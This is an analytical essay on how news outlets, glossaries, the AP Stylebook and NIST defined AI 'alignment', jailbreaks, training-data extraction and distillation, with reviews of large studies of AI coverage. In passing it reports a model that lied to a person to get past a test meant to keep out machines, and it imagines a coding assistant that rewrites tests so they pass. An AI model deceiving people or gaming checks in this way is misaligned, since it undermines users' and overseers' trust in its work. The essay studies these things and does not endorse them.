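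The phrases in TIME's glossary about "arbitrary goals" and a strategy "to seek power" look like compressed versions of an argument in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The argument rests on two theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. The second is that an intelligent agent will try to survive, improve itself and acquire resources if doing so helps it achieve its goal, whatever that goal is. Readers of the glossary got the conclusion without these premises, so they had little basis for deciding whether to believe it.

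In December 2023, shortly after the Cambridge Dictionary picked "hallucinate" as its word of the year, the Harvard Gazette asked Harvard professors to choose theirs. In *One way of putting it* (2023), two professors defined alignment quite differently.

Steven Pinker, a psychologist, called "alignment" a catchword for concerns about whether AI systems have the same goals as humans. He wrote that it came from a fear that future systems would be agents with goals of their own, not just tools. In this view, engineers might tell a very clever system to eliminate cancer and leave it to find a method, and it might do so by exterminating humans. The system might also "megalomaniacally" adopt goals by itself. Pinker distanced himself from this catastrophe framing by attributing it to "some worriers" and calling it "Doomerism".

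Pinker also recorded a milder sense in which alignment is a synonym for AI safety and covers problems such as bias and deepfakes. Pinker wrote that this had led to the firing of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the month before. The board publicly explained the firing by saying that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. It didn't mention bias or deepfakes.

Isaac Kohane, who chairs Harvard's department of biomedical informatics, described the "somewhat Sisyphean effort" to stop chatbots from spouting nonsense, biases or talk of taking over the world. He compared alignment to teaching a very smart parrot not to shame its owner in front of a grandmother, and summed it up as the art of keeping "our AI pals" well behaved. This treats a takeover as an embarrassing thing for a chatbot to say. The definition mentions human values, societal norms and ethics, but it belongs mainly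 with the control framing because it has researchers correcting the chatbot's output through programming and retraining.

The New York Times published a glossary on 27 March 2023, which the business school MIT Sloan credits as the inspiration for its own. MIT Sloan's glossary defines bias, hallucination and emergent behaviour, but not alignment. This is weak evidence that the Times also left out alignment, since MIT Sloan may not have kept every term.

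Trade publishers and universities also offered definitions. TechTarget, which writes for people who buy and run business technology, defined AI alignment as trying to get a system "to function as intended". *What is AI Alignment?*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), defined it more broadly as making a system's goals and behaviour match what people actually want, including "our values, rules, and intentions". That phrase groups together most of what Gabriel distinguished.

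### Whose goals count

The table classifies each definition by its main framing, using only the alignment entry itself except where it notes a second entry.

| Source | Date | Alignment, in brief | Framing | Whose goals count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta Magazine | December 2022 | Getting machines to do what people mean | Control, then catastrophe and values | Humans; the essay asks which ones |
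| TIME | 2023 | Keeping powerful AI from harming humanity | Catastrophe | "Human values" |
| CNET, in BusinessGhana | By September 2023 | Tweaking an AI to get the desired outcome | Control | Unstated; developers implied |
| The Conversation | Undated | A gap between objectives and output | Control, values and present harms | "Our" objectives; human values |
| Axios | November 2023 | A match between builders' and systems' goals | Control; catastrophe in a second entry | The people building AI |
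| Pinker, in Harvard Gazette | December 2023 | Concern about whether AI shares human goals | Catastrophe, reported sceptically; present harms | Humans |
| Kohane, in Harvard Gazette | December 2023 | Keeping chatbots well behaved | Control, with some values | Human values and social norms |
| TechTarget | Undated | Getting a system to work as intended | Control | Unstated |
| Stanford HAI (not a news source) | Undated | Matching AI to what people want | Control and values | "People" |

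Of these news outlets, only Axios specified a group whose goals count. The others wrote "our", "human" or "desired", or did not mention anyone. A word like "our" is convenient in a short definition, but it implies that the company, its customers and everyone else have the same goals, when the main dispute about alignment is over whose goals should count.

These definitions can lead to different judgments of the same system. In 2022, OpenAI's researchers imagined a chatbot that a business customer uses to keep people on its platform for as long as possible. The chatbot is aligned by CNET's definition, because it produces the desired outcome, and by TechTarget's, because it functions as intended. Whether it is aligned by Axios' definition depends on whether "the people building AI" are the business or the laboratory that trained the model. The Conversation's entry supports both answers, since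 the output matches the objective but the system may go against human values. TIME's entry hardly applies, because a chatbot of this kind can't overpower people.

Deliberate misuse causes a similar problem for these definitions, because a misused AI may do exactly what somebody wants. Quanta's essay quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who worried at least as much about powerful AI "weaponized by bad humans" as about AI that deceives people in order to destroy them.

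CNET's definition resembles the plainer wording that LaCroix and colleagues later recommended, so it was not simply a mistake. But their wording specifies the preferences of developers or users, which CNET's entry omits.

The phrase a writer chose to define may also have mattered. The Conversation's entry is headed "Alignment problem", and TIME's, though headed "Alignment", begins with "the alignment problem". That phrase naturally leads to a description of something going wrong. CNET, TechTarget and Axios defined alignment itself, and CNET and TechTarget both described an activity. The pattern is small and imperfect, since Kohane and Stanford's institute included human values when defining "alignment" alone. Still, a writer who left out "problem" may have narrowed the definition without meaning to take a side.

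These definitions cannot show how common each framing was in the news, which would require counting framings across thousands of articles. They are not a random sample, and none comes from the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post or Reuters. Academics, not reporters, wrote several of them. Few readers consult a glossary, and most people who encountered the word in 2023 probably did so in passing, in a story about ChatGPT or Altman's firing. The glossaries do show that other framings appeared alongside the control framing from the beginning, and that a reader's first idea of alignment could depend on which site a search engine offered.

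### The AP Stylebook

The Associated Press may have had more influence on coverage than any glossary, because journalists at many news organisations follow its stylebook. In *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*, Meir announced ten new AI terms in August 2023 and named three: generative artificial intelligence, training data and algorithmic bias. These three are terms for discussing AI products and present harms. Meir didn't name the other seven, which may or may not have included alignment.

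The advice that came with the terms had the same emphasis. AP told journalists to beware of far-fetched claims from developers, and not to quote company representatives on the power of their technology without checking what they said. It asked for coverage of who makes money from a tool and which communities it may hurt, and warned against "focusing entirely on far-off futures" while neglecting current concerns. Garance Burke, an investigative journalist at AP, led the work after a fellowship on AI at Stanford.

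The word "entirely" limits the guidance. TIME's glossary would satisfy it, because its entry on alignment appears alongside entries on bias, job losses and labelling work, but a newspaper that wrote about alignment only as a defence against extinction would not. The guidance was therefore a reason to add present harms to a story, not to leave out catastrophe.

AP also told journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to AI systems. Axios and Pinker both defined alignment by comparing people's goals with the goals of machines, and a strict editor might have objected to the idea that software has goals. CNET's definition avoids this problem because the desired outcome is that of the person tweaking the AI. AP's rule was meant to curb hype, but it could have made definitions that frame alignment as control easier to publish. Finding out whether any editor applied the rule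 this way would require comparing drafts, or articles from before and after August 2023.

AP has since expanded its chapter on AI, but *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* (Roush, 2026) does not list alignment among the additions. Those listed for the 58th edition of May 2026 are "AI agent", for systems that act on a person's behalf; "AI slop", for low-quality, mass-produced content; and "vibe coding", for writing software with AI's help, a term AP advises journalists to use only in quotations.

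### How CNET's wording spread

Other writers soon reused CNET's definition. On 11 September 2023 the Philippine Daily Inquirer published *The 25 most important AI words everyone should know* (Arasa, 2023), which Asia News Network also carried. Arasa credited CNET for the definition of AI safety. The alignment entry has no credit but follows CNET's closely. It defines alignment as adjusting a system to better produce desired results, which may involve moderating content to maintain positive interactions with humans.

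Arasa slightly changed the meaning of CNET's definition in paraphrasing it. CNET had offered content moderation and positive interactions as two separate examples, and Arasa made one the means to the other. More importantly, Arasa added two examples of a different kind. One was an AI photo editor that had turned a picture of Rona Wang, an Asian student at MIT, into one of a white woman. Its makers had to "review its alignment". The other was Pope Francis's call for AI to serve the good of humanity. Inquirer readers therefore got a broader definition than CNET's, one that covered racial bias and a religious view of the common good as well as tweaking.

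The clearest case of copying is in the *Generative AI Glossary* that the public relations firm FINN Partners published on 18 January 2024. It defined alignment as "The process of tweaking an AI to better produce the desired outcome." This is CNET's sentence except for the first three words and the missing examples, and FINN doesn't credit CNET on the page. More than a dozen other entries match CNET's as closely, including those for "foom" and for cognitive computing, which is defined as "Another term for artificial intelligence".

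Two details make coincidence very unlikely. Under "data augmentation", FINN printed a lightly reworded version of CNET's definition of deep learning, which describes a subfield of machine learning, inspired by the human brain, that recognises patterns in pictures, sound and text. Deep learning comes right after data augmentation in CNET's alphabetical list, so someone at the firm probably skipped a line while copying. FINN also repeated CNET's remark that ChatGPT had data only up to 2021 and no connection to the internet, then added a note that this was true only of the free version, which looks like an editor's correction to an older text.

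This case does well on two of the four tests of media influence, timing and matching wording. CNET published its glossary at least four months earlier, and the shared phrases are distinctive enough to count as text reuse. CNET and the later texts could have drawn on a common source, but nothing in the known copies points to one. A news outlet's definition of alignment reached a firm that advises other companies on what to say.

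It is much harder to show that the definition affected anybody's views. FINN was compiling a list, not describing its own safety work or advising a legislature, and there is no sign that a client used the definition. The firm also did not rely on CNET alone. Under "Safety and security terms", it separately defined "alignment problem" as keeping AI systems "within ethical boundaries and aligned with human values". FINN thus printed the control and values framings on one page, under headwords that differ by a single word, without suggesting that they might conflict.

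Other institutions didn't take their definitions from the press. The US military's AI lexicon, on ai.mil, defines the alignment problem as a situation in which a system's responses don't correspond to human moral or aesthetic preferences. One possible reason it gives is that the system looks for tractable answers to complicated social problems. The lexicon credits Brian Christian's 2020 book *The Alignment Problem*. None of the news glossaries mentions aesthetic preferences, which suggests the definition didn't come from them.

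### Glossaries in 2025 and 2026

As chatbots became ordinary products, some glossaries dropped alignment or never included it. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean*, from April 2025, doesn't include alignment among its 19 terms, although the magazine had published an essay on the subject in 2022. It does include reinforcement learning, with a note that it now helps models avoid hallucinations. *З'явився глосарій штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) is a Ukrainian translation of a glossary that the technology site TechCrunch published in July 2026. It goes from artificial general intelligence to AI agents and then to API endpoints, with no entry for "alignment" or "AI alignment" where either would fall alphabetically.

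Journalists also began writing about the industry's vocabulary itself. In Marketplace's *The hidden meanings of the AI industry's favorite words*, the reporter Karen Hao discussed terms that mean one thing to companies and another to the public. The main example was "safety". Technology leaders used it for concerns about machine learning systems behaving in unintended ways, while users and policymakers often used it for privacy violations, bias, disinformation and risks to children. Most of the 2023 glossaries lacked this kind of warning that someone using a word may not mean what the reader thinks.

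By the autumn of 2026, alignment was news in its own right. On 26 October, the regional French site Toulouse7 published *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a one-minute explainer on the word, because problems of alignment had caused debate and even controversy in recent months. The same month, CBS News published a glossary, *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, with a video in which a safety advocate calls for serious oversight if AI threatens humanity with extinction. Readers of these pieces needed the word to follow a public argument, not mainly to make sense of a new product as in 2023.

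CNET's definition of alignment survived almost unchanged in the 2026 edition of its glossary, *Your AI Glossary*, by Khan and Skillings. The edition has 54 terms and much new text. The editors rewrote the entry on hallucination and added "AI psychosis", "slop" and "claw", a kind of agent that works through the files on a user's computer. In the alignment entry they changed only "positive interactions toward humans" to "positive interactions with humans", so someone had apparently reread the entry and thought the rest still good.

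The new edition also has an entry for "sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to agree with users even when their reasoning is flawed. Under CNET's definition of alignment, a sycophantic chatbot could count as well aligned because it maintains positive interactions with humans.

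## How news reports defined jailbreaks and extraction

Reporters agreed much more on what "jailbreak" meant than on what "alignment" meant. *Breaking ChatGPT* (Getahun, 2023) described users who had tried from the start to get the chatbot "to break its own rules". The programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an article about OpenAI's efforts to stop users tricking ChatGPT "into behaving badly (known as jailbreaking)". Scientific American described people convincing chatbots to ignore "preset rules". In each case, a user gets a chatbot to break a rule. The phrase "its own rules" is slightly misleading because OpenAI wrote them, as Getahun's article also explained.

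Some reports treated a successful jailbreak as a prank, others treated it as a security flaw, and a few came close to treating it as proof that the developer had never aligned the model.

### Prank, security flaw or proof

The fullest account of jailbreaking as a prank was Rachel Metz's 2023 Bloomberg article, *Sidestepping ChatGPT’s guardrails ‘like a video game’ for jailbreak enthusiasts*. Metz defined a jailbreak as a way around restrictions that stop AI programs from being used harmfully, abetting crimes or espousing hate speech. The article's main subject, 22-year-old student Alex Albert, compared a successful jailbreak to unlocking the next level of a game. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society saw "playful hacker behavior" in the tradition of the 1950s hobbyists who manipulated phone systems, but added that people could also use jailbreaks in less playful ways.

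Defining a jailbreak as a prank makes the user responsible and implies that not much needs fixing. OpenAI told Metz that it encouraged people to push the limits of its models, but would warn, suspend or ban anyone who kept breaking its policies. Its president, Greg Brockman, was considering paying people who reported weak spots, which would treat the pranksters as testers. Some of the uses Metz described were harmless, such as imitating Hemingway or predicting a basketball tournament, and others involved weapons. Editors could choose which uses to stress. Fortune's headline for the story included the words "despite real-world dangers", while the South African site TechCentral ran it as *Jailbreaking AI chatbots is tech's new pastime* (2023).

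Cade Metz (2023) of the New York Times treated jailbreaks as security flaws in a July report. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety had found a way to "poke holes" in the safety systems of the leading chatbots. They told the companies before publishing, as is customary with software flaws. Under this definition, the developer is responsible and the remedy is a patch. The companies could block the particular attacks the researchers had found, but nobody knew how to prevent all attacks of the kind. Apostol Vassilev, of the computer security division at the US standards agency NIST, said in a news release (NIST, 2024) that anyone who claimed to know how was "selling snake oil".

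News reports that described jailbreaks as technical flaws did not always suggest a purely technical remedy. Somesh Jha, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison who also worked for Google, told Cade Metz of the New York Times that governments might legislate if such vulnerabilities kept turning up. Scientific American, by contrast, described developers racing to patch each new technique in "a cat-and-mouse game", which leaves the work to the developers. Only the Times article gave readers a reason to think that companies might not be able to deal with jailbreaks alone.

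None of these reports stated outright that jailbreaks proved a model had never been aligned. Vice came closest, explaining that ChatGPT's moderation tools kept the model from promoting hateful speech or conspiracies, and that AI already had "its own baked-in biases" from text on the internet. On that view, a jailbreak would expose a problem the developer had hidden. The developer would be responsible for how it had trained the model, not just for the failure of its moderation tools, and a patch would only hide the problem again. The remedy would be to train the model differently or not release it.

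A jailbreak shows that a user can defeat the training that makes a model refuse, but it does not prove that the model has bad goals. The model may just follow instructions too readily. A jailbreak is better evidence against a company's claim that it has given its chatbot dependable values. Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher who had helped to test the technology behind ChatGPT, made this more limited point when he described "the brittleness of the defenses" to the Times.

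### Guardrails and alignment

"Guardrails" usually meant restrictions on output. Getahun used the word for rules meant to keep ChatGPT off certain topics, and Rachel Metz used it for what governs "what the bots can and can’t say". Press reports often didn't distinguish between restricting a model's output and guiding its behavior.

The title of the Carnegie Mellon paper included the phrase "aligned language models", but Cade Metz's article never used the word "alignment" and referred to guardrails throughout. That word suited the attacks, because the researchers were testing whether chatbots would refuse harmful requests. But the article also applied it to more than refusals. Before OpenAI released its latest model, outside testers had found that it could be coaxed into suggesting how to buy illegal firearms, and that it could potentially hire a person to get past an online test designed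 to keep out machines and lie about why it needed help. Metz wrote that OpenAI added guardrails to prevent "these things".

The firearms advice is a case of misuse, in which a user wants something the developer forbids. In the other case, the system itself deceives someone to finish a task, which is much closer to what alignment researchers worry about. Readers could easily conclude that one kind of restriction deals with both.

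Refusal training affects which requests a model turns down, while alignment also concerns what the model tries to do when it accepts one. For example, a coding assistant could correctly refuse every request for malicious software and still pursue the wrong goal on a request it accepts. If a customer asks it to repair a program so that it passes its tests, it might rewrite the tests instead.

This confusion did not start with the press. Chris Smith, writing for the technology site BGR, quoted a researcher who thought that "breaking the alignment of current chatbots" could do only limited harm. The phrase implies that alignment means the restrictions, since those are what a user can break with a prompt. Under the control framing, refusal is part of alignment, because a model that did everything its developer wanted would also refuse what its developer had forbidden. But reports that mentioned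 only guardrails treated refusal as all of alignment. Rachel Metz came close to stating the control framing directly when she called the ethical behaviour of chatbots "a technical problem of potentially immense importance".

### Leaked training data

Reports on extraction tended to use plainer verbs, such as "reveal" and "leak". In late 2023 a team mostly from Google's DeepMind got ChatGPT to reproduce pieces of its training data. In a summary under its headline, 404 Media's *Google Researchers’ Attack Prompts ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* described ChatGPT as "full of sensitive private information" and as a program that "spits out verbatim text" from CNN, Wikipedia and other sites. The experiment supported both complaints, one about privacy and the other about copying.

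Iyer (2023), in *New Study Suggests ChatGPT Vulnerability with Potential Privacy Implications*, focused mainly on privacy. Iyer quoted Justin Sherman, the founder of an advisory firm, who thought the results confirmed that the "publicly available information" approach to collecting training data was "incredibly reductive and outdated". Sherman was criticizing how the data was collected, so if he is right, a company that blocks the attack still holds information it should perhaps never have gathered.

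A New York Times article, reprinted in the Oman Observer as *How strangers got my email from ChatGPT* (2024), described how Rui Zhu, a doctoral candidate at Indiana University, had emailed the reporter at an address that an OpenAI model had supplied. The summary above the article warned that such tools might reveal much more sensitive information "with just a bit of tweaking". CNET's glossary had also used the word "tweaking" to define alignment.

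IAPP's *Researchers claim they found personal information using AI*, a notice for privacy professionals, reported that Zhu had obtained the addresses of more than 30 Times employees. It quoted Zhu's claim that users could "bypass the model’s restrictions on responding to privacy-related queries". That wording describes extraction as a kind of jailbreak and suggests that stronger restrictions would solve the problem, although Sherman's argument suggests they wouldn't.

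### The New York Times against OpenAI

Extraction became a copyright matter on 27 December 2023, when the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft. DW's *ChatGPT* (2023) reported that the Times accused the companies of using millions of articles without permission to "free-ride" on its investment. As evidence, the Times submitted examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word.

OpenAI (2024) replied that this "regurgitation" was a "rare bug", and that the Times seemed to have misused the product by entering "intentionally manipulated prompts". OpenAI would be responsible for a bug and the Times for misuse, but the remedy for both is to make the models more resistant to "adversarial attacks", which OpenAI said it was already doing. Neither explanation would require OpenAI to pay for articles. In a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2024), the newspaper's lawyer, Ian Crosby, returned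 to the issue of training, writing that OpenAI had conceded using the Times's work to build ChatGPT.

In February 2024 OpenAI's lawyers claimed that the New York Times had "paid someone to hack" the company's products and had needed "tens of thousands of attempts" to get its evidence, as Chadwick (2024) reported in *OpenAI claims New York Times 'hacked' ChatGPT in court filing*. Chadwick also quoted the lawsuit's own description, "output that recites Times content verbatim". The headline of Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says New York Times Used Prompt Hacking for Articles* (2024) attributed the charge to OpenAI but printed "prompt hacking" without quotation marks. Gizmodo said it wasn't clear what OpenAI meant and guessed that the Times had hired a contractor to test the chatbot. The Times answered in court that OpenAI was accusing it of wrongdoing for "detecting OpenAI’s theft", as Bloomberg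 Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024) reported.

The vocabulary did not settle the case, and in April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead. IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reports that Stein found the publishers' many examples, together with their allegations of "widely publicized" cases, made it plausible that users were infringing copyright through OpenAI's and Microsoft's products. That was enough to sustain a claim that the two companies had contributed to the infringement, so blaming users does not necessarily clear a developer.

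The ruling is also a rare case in which publicity about extraction was part of an official's reasoning. However, Stein referred to publicity about incidents, and the quoted passage does not depend on the words reporters chose. A judge at that stage also takes a plaintiff's factual allegations as true.

*OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers asserting rights in 10.8 million works were still waiting for a summary judgment ruling in early November 2026. In their October brief, as summarised in *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (PayAuthors, 2026), the publishers argue that OpenAI designed "content extractors" to strip copyright information from articles. They describe OpenAI as the one extracting, which is how critics of the industry had used the word all along.

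### Distillation and the dispute with China

Developers use the word "distillation" for copying a model by training another on its answers. They also distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. The practice was already familiar in the industry when reporters were explaining ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*, reported that Zhang Yiming, founder of the Chinese company ByteDance, had barred its researchers from distilling competitors' models and accepted that this would slow their progress.

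By 2026 the same practice had become a matter of national security. On 8 September, American agencies including the National Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. Anthropic separately named seven laboratories in China as the source of campaigns against its model Claude. The next day, a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called distillation "essentially a neutral technical approach" that American companies also used, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. The spokesperson said that calling it an attack was a double standard.

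American accounts often added a word that settled this question in advance, such as "adversarial" in the title of *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the policy group SCSP. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026) used the milder verb "taps" but warned that the practice could undercut American export controls on chips. AsiaOne's version, *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026), said Reuters had reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The Information's *Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* then described Chinese developers "rushing to extract capabilities" from Google's models.

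This presentation places responsibility on foreign companies, and the natural remedies are blocked accounts, sanctions and tighter export rules. The evidence that laboratories in China use distillation is fairly strong, but EconoTimes pointed out that the September and Anthropic disclosures don't measure how much the country's AI industry depends on it.

The charge of a double standard has some force. Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case* reported that the US government had told the court that training on copyrighted texts shouldn't expose developers to broad liability. In both disputes, a developer trains a model on text that another party invested in producing, and that party objects. American officials could reply that fair use is a copyright doctrine that doesn't decide security questions, and that a rival model's answers can transfer abilities that newspaper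 articles can't. The two positions may therefore be legally consistent, but readers who saw the first practice called "training" and the second "extraction" probably wouldn't have noticed the similarity.

### NIST's definitions

NIST publishes a glossary of attacks on machine learning, which provides a standard to compare press definitions with. One edition came out in January 2024 (NIST, 2024), and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) revised it in March 2025.

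| Term | Usual meaning in the press | Vassilev and colleagues' glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Getting a chatbot to break its rules | A user's attack on restrictions placed on a model's output |
| Guardrails | Limits on what a chatbot will say or do | No entry |
| Training data extraction | A chatbot leaking or reciting what it learned from | An attacker's ability to obtain training data by prompting |
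| Model extraction | Copying a rival's abilities, usually called distillation | Obtaining details of a model's architecture or parameters; no entry for distillation |

The 2024 edition defined a jailbreak as circumventing "safety and moderation features". The revision replaced this with "restrictions placed on model outputs", which also covers rules that have little to do with safety, such as one against predicting basketball results. The new wording is also more neutral than "behaving badly", because it leaves open whether the restriction is a good one.

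Vassilev and colleagues separated some of what reporters combined under "guardrails". Their index of attacks lists "misaligned outputs" separately from "misuse violations". They classify misaligned outputs as integrity violations, in which an attacker forces a system to perform against its intended objectives. The glossary has no entry for alignment. The document excludes failures that occur without an attacker, so it would not cover the coding assistant that rewrites its tests.

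NIST's terms for extraction fit OpenAI's account of the lawsuit better than the newspaper's. They count anyone who gets a model to reproduce its training data as an attacker, even a publisher recovering its own articles. The definition assigns no legal blame, but it also leaves out who owned the text. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" broadly too, to cover proprietary information about a model as well as sensitive information about people.

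Vassilev and colleagues based their NIST document on a literature review and conversations with experts, not on newspapers. Their definition of model extraction doesn't clearly cover the accusation that American agencies made in 2026, because a company can train on the answers of a rival's model without learning anything about that model's architecture or parameters.

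## What large studies of AI coverage measured

Several research teams have each analysed thousands of news articles about AI, recording how often journalists mentioned danger, which dangers they chose and whom they quoted. None of these studies reports how many articles mentioned alignment, so they are only indirect evidence about the control framing. They do show fairly clearly what else readers were learning about AI risk at the time.

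### Coverage before ChatGPT

Most English-language coverage of AI before ChatGPT was favourable. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) reviewed earlier research, including Chuan, Tsai and Cho's 2019 study of American newspapers, and found that most studies reported a positive tone overall. The amount of coverage began to rise steeply around 2014–2016. When journalists wrote about dangers, they mostly covered bias, job losses, loss of control, or catastrophes such as war.

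*Method, Mind, and Morality* cites a 2017 analysis of 30 years of New York Times coverage, which found that concern about losing control of AI was growing alongside hopes for better healthcare. This concern, the main idea of the catastrophe framing, therefore reached newspaper readers well before most reporters had to define alignment, and readers could pick it up without seeing the word.

A useful baseline is a study of 3,098 articles that the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo published between January 2010 and May 2021. The researchers used a computer to sort the articles by vocabulary into 14 groups, which they called frames. Ryazanov and colleagues object that groups such as "AI & Healthcare" are topics rather than frames, and Graves-Sandriman makes the same complaint about much of this literature. The researchers then searched for words associated with four risks: biased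 data, surveillance, cybercrime or cyberwar, and false information. Somewhat more than half of the articles mentioned at least one of these risks, most often bias, and the tone became more critical over the decade. The search did not cover extinction or machines with the wrong goals, so it could not show how often articles mentioned them.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, collected the 208 articles with AI as a central topic that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published from July 2021 to June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article by hand on 40 variables. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 per cent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 per cent. The Journal's coverage was the most favourable and the Post's the least.

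Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present. The most common complaint was that AI did not work well enough, which appeared in 53 per cent of articles. Concerns about power, regulation and oversight appeared in 27 per cent, and concerns about bias or inequality in 25 per cent. Only 9 per cent mentioned an unforeseen or runaway risk. Five articles mentioned mass unemployment, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Grand promises were also rare, and reporters wrote more often about AI that had failed to meet such promises, like IBM's Watson.

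So the typical story in these papers was about a product and how well it worked. Defining alignment as adjusting a product would have fitted easily into such coverage, though Vicsek and colleagues did not look for that definition.

### What changed after ChatGPT's release

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used Google to search 18 of the most visited English-language news sites that did not require a subscription, including the BBC, CNN, the Daily Mail, Fox News and the Times of India. After they removed duplicates and articles that did not mention AI in the text, 5,846 remained. The monthly average rose from 132 articles to 842, a little more than sixfold, although they call the increase tenfold in the abstract.

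Ryazanov and colleagues based their method on frame semantics, a theory from linguistics in which a word calls up a small scene with roles for the people and things in it. "Warning", for instance, calls up a scene with a speaker and a topic. In a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images, the artists are the speaker and the images are part of the topic. The researchers ran a program that found about 420,000 such scenes in the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI, and then picked out the kinds of scene that involve danger, crime, weapons or deception.

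These semantic frames cover much less than the frames Entman described. A "Warning" frame records that somebody warned about something, but not what the speaker thought had caused the danger or what anyone should do about it. The control and catastrophe framings differ on those two points.

Danger frames did become more common after the release. The share of articles with at least one rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Part of that rise may have occurred because later articles mentioned AI more often, 11.8 times on average against 8.8, which gave each article more chances to contain a danger frame. Measuring danger frames as a share of all frames avoids this problem, and that share also rose, from 1.76 to 2.19 per cent. The share for "warning" tripled, and the share for a frame about risky situations nearly doubled.

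Two annotators, one trained in computer science and one in social science, also read 200 sentences with danger frames from each period. Before the release, one judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the sentences and the other in 31 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 64 and 67.5 per cent. Many of the remaining sentences described AI helping against some other danger, or described no clear risk. These figures cover only sentences that already contained a danger frame, so they do not show that two-thirds of all AI coverage had become negative.

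Much of the increase came from particular misuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. The rest came from sentences about very broad or unspecified dangers, such as "AI risks" that the journalist didn't explain. These sentences rose from 13 to 28 per cent of the sample by one annotator's count, and from 16 to 30.5 per cent by the other's.

Ryazanov and colleagues suggest that "AI" was becoming a floating signifier, a term that takes on new meanings as people use it. Kirk and colleagues had made a similar argument about "alignment". This vagueness may matter more than the alarm in explaining what effect definitions had. A reader who has heard many warnings about unspecified risks is worried but has no explanation of the cause, and might accept the first one offered. That would give a short definition more influence than its length suggests, but this is a guess about readers that a study of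 texts cannot confirm.

The growth in alarm does not seem to have come from more attention to superintelligence. About 1.9 per cent of the articles mentioned artificial general intelligence, or AGI, both before and after the release. The number of such articles still rose from 15 to 100 because total coverage grew, which made an ordinary newspaper reader far more likely to come across the term.

One danger frame, which covers undesirable situations, became less common. The word "problem" triggered it 82 per cent of the time, so a reference to "the alignment problem" would probably have been counted under this frame without being distinguished from other kinds of problem. A sentence about engineers making AI follow human values might not have triggered any danger frame.

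### Which risks the news reported

Two studies from 2025 sorted reported harms by type. The larger, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers English-language outlets in 27 countries from January 2022 to October 2024. It used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarise every negative effect of AI described in the text of 42,853 articles. GPT-4o found such effects in 16,312 articles and then assigned each summary to a category.

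| Risk category | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, including jobs, deception and politics | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, including privacy and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, including over-reliance and mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety, including hate speech and sexual images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could appear in several rows. Nearly everything in the table outside the existential row belongs to the present-harms framing. The harms the press described most often were lost jobs, manipulation, invasions of privacy and discrimination, which is some evidence that it did not teach readers to see AI risk as a technical matter.

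The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, which leaves out the most relevant category, system and operational risks. This category includes poor performance, security flaws and unsafe operation, and was the third largest, with 14.2 per cent of all effects. Allaham and colleagues dropped it from the main analysis because GPT-4o recognised only about half of the cases that human coders had put there. If reporters did describe AI risk in terms of faulty machines, many of the examples would be in this category.

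Misalignment is part of the existential category, which also includes extinction, loss of control and AI-driven war. The 7.2 per cent comes to about 1,180 articles and is probably a little too high. In a test on 1,060 effects that people had already coded, GPT-4o found 36 of the 38 existential ones but wrongly labelled about a dozen others as existential. The instructions printed in the paper also define existential threats, apparently by mistake, as unequal access to AI technology, which nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks just above. GPT-4o seems to have relied on the category's name instead, since it did well on the test.

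The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), uses the same news database and period as the first. It covers the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It applies a different coding scheme, the seven domains of MIT's AI Risk Repository, but is not independent confirmation of the first study. About 19 per cent of the 12,385 articles that reported harms fell into the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations". The share ranged from 14 per cent in Australia to 21 per cent in Israel.

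That domain combines very different topics: AI that pursues goals in conflict with human ones, AI with dangerous abilities, AI that works badly, AI that nobody can explain, and the welfare of AI systems. In the American sample, left-leaning outlets tended to report failures of ability, including "crude guardrails that can be easily broken", while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm or extinction. The left-leaning coverage is closer to the control framing and the right-leaning coverage to the catastrophe framing, but the published percentages add them together.

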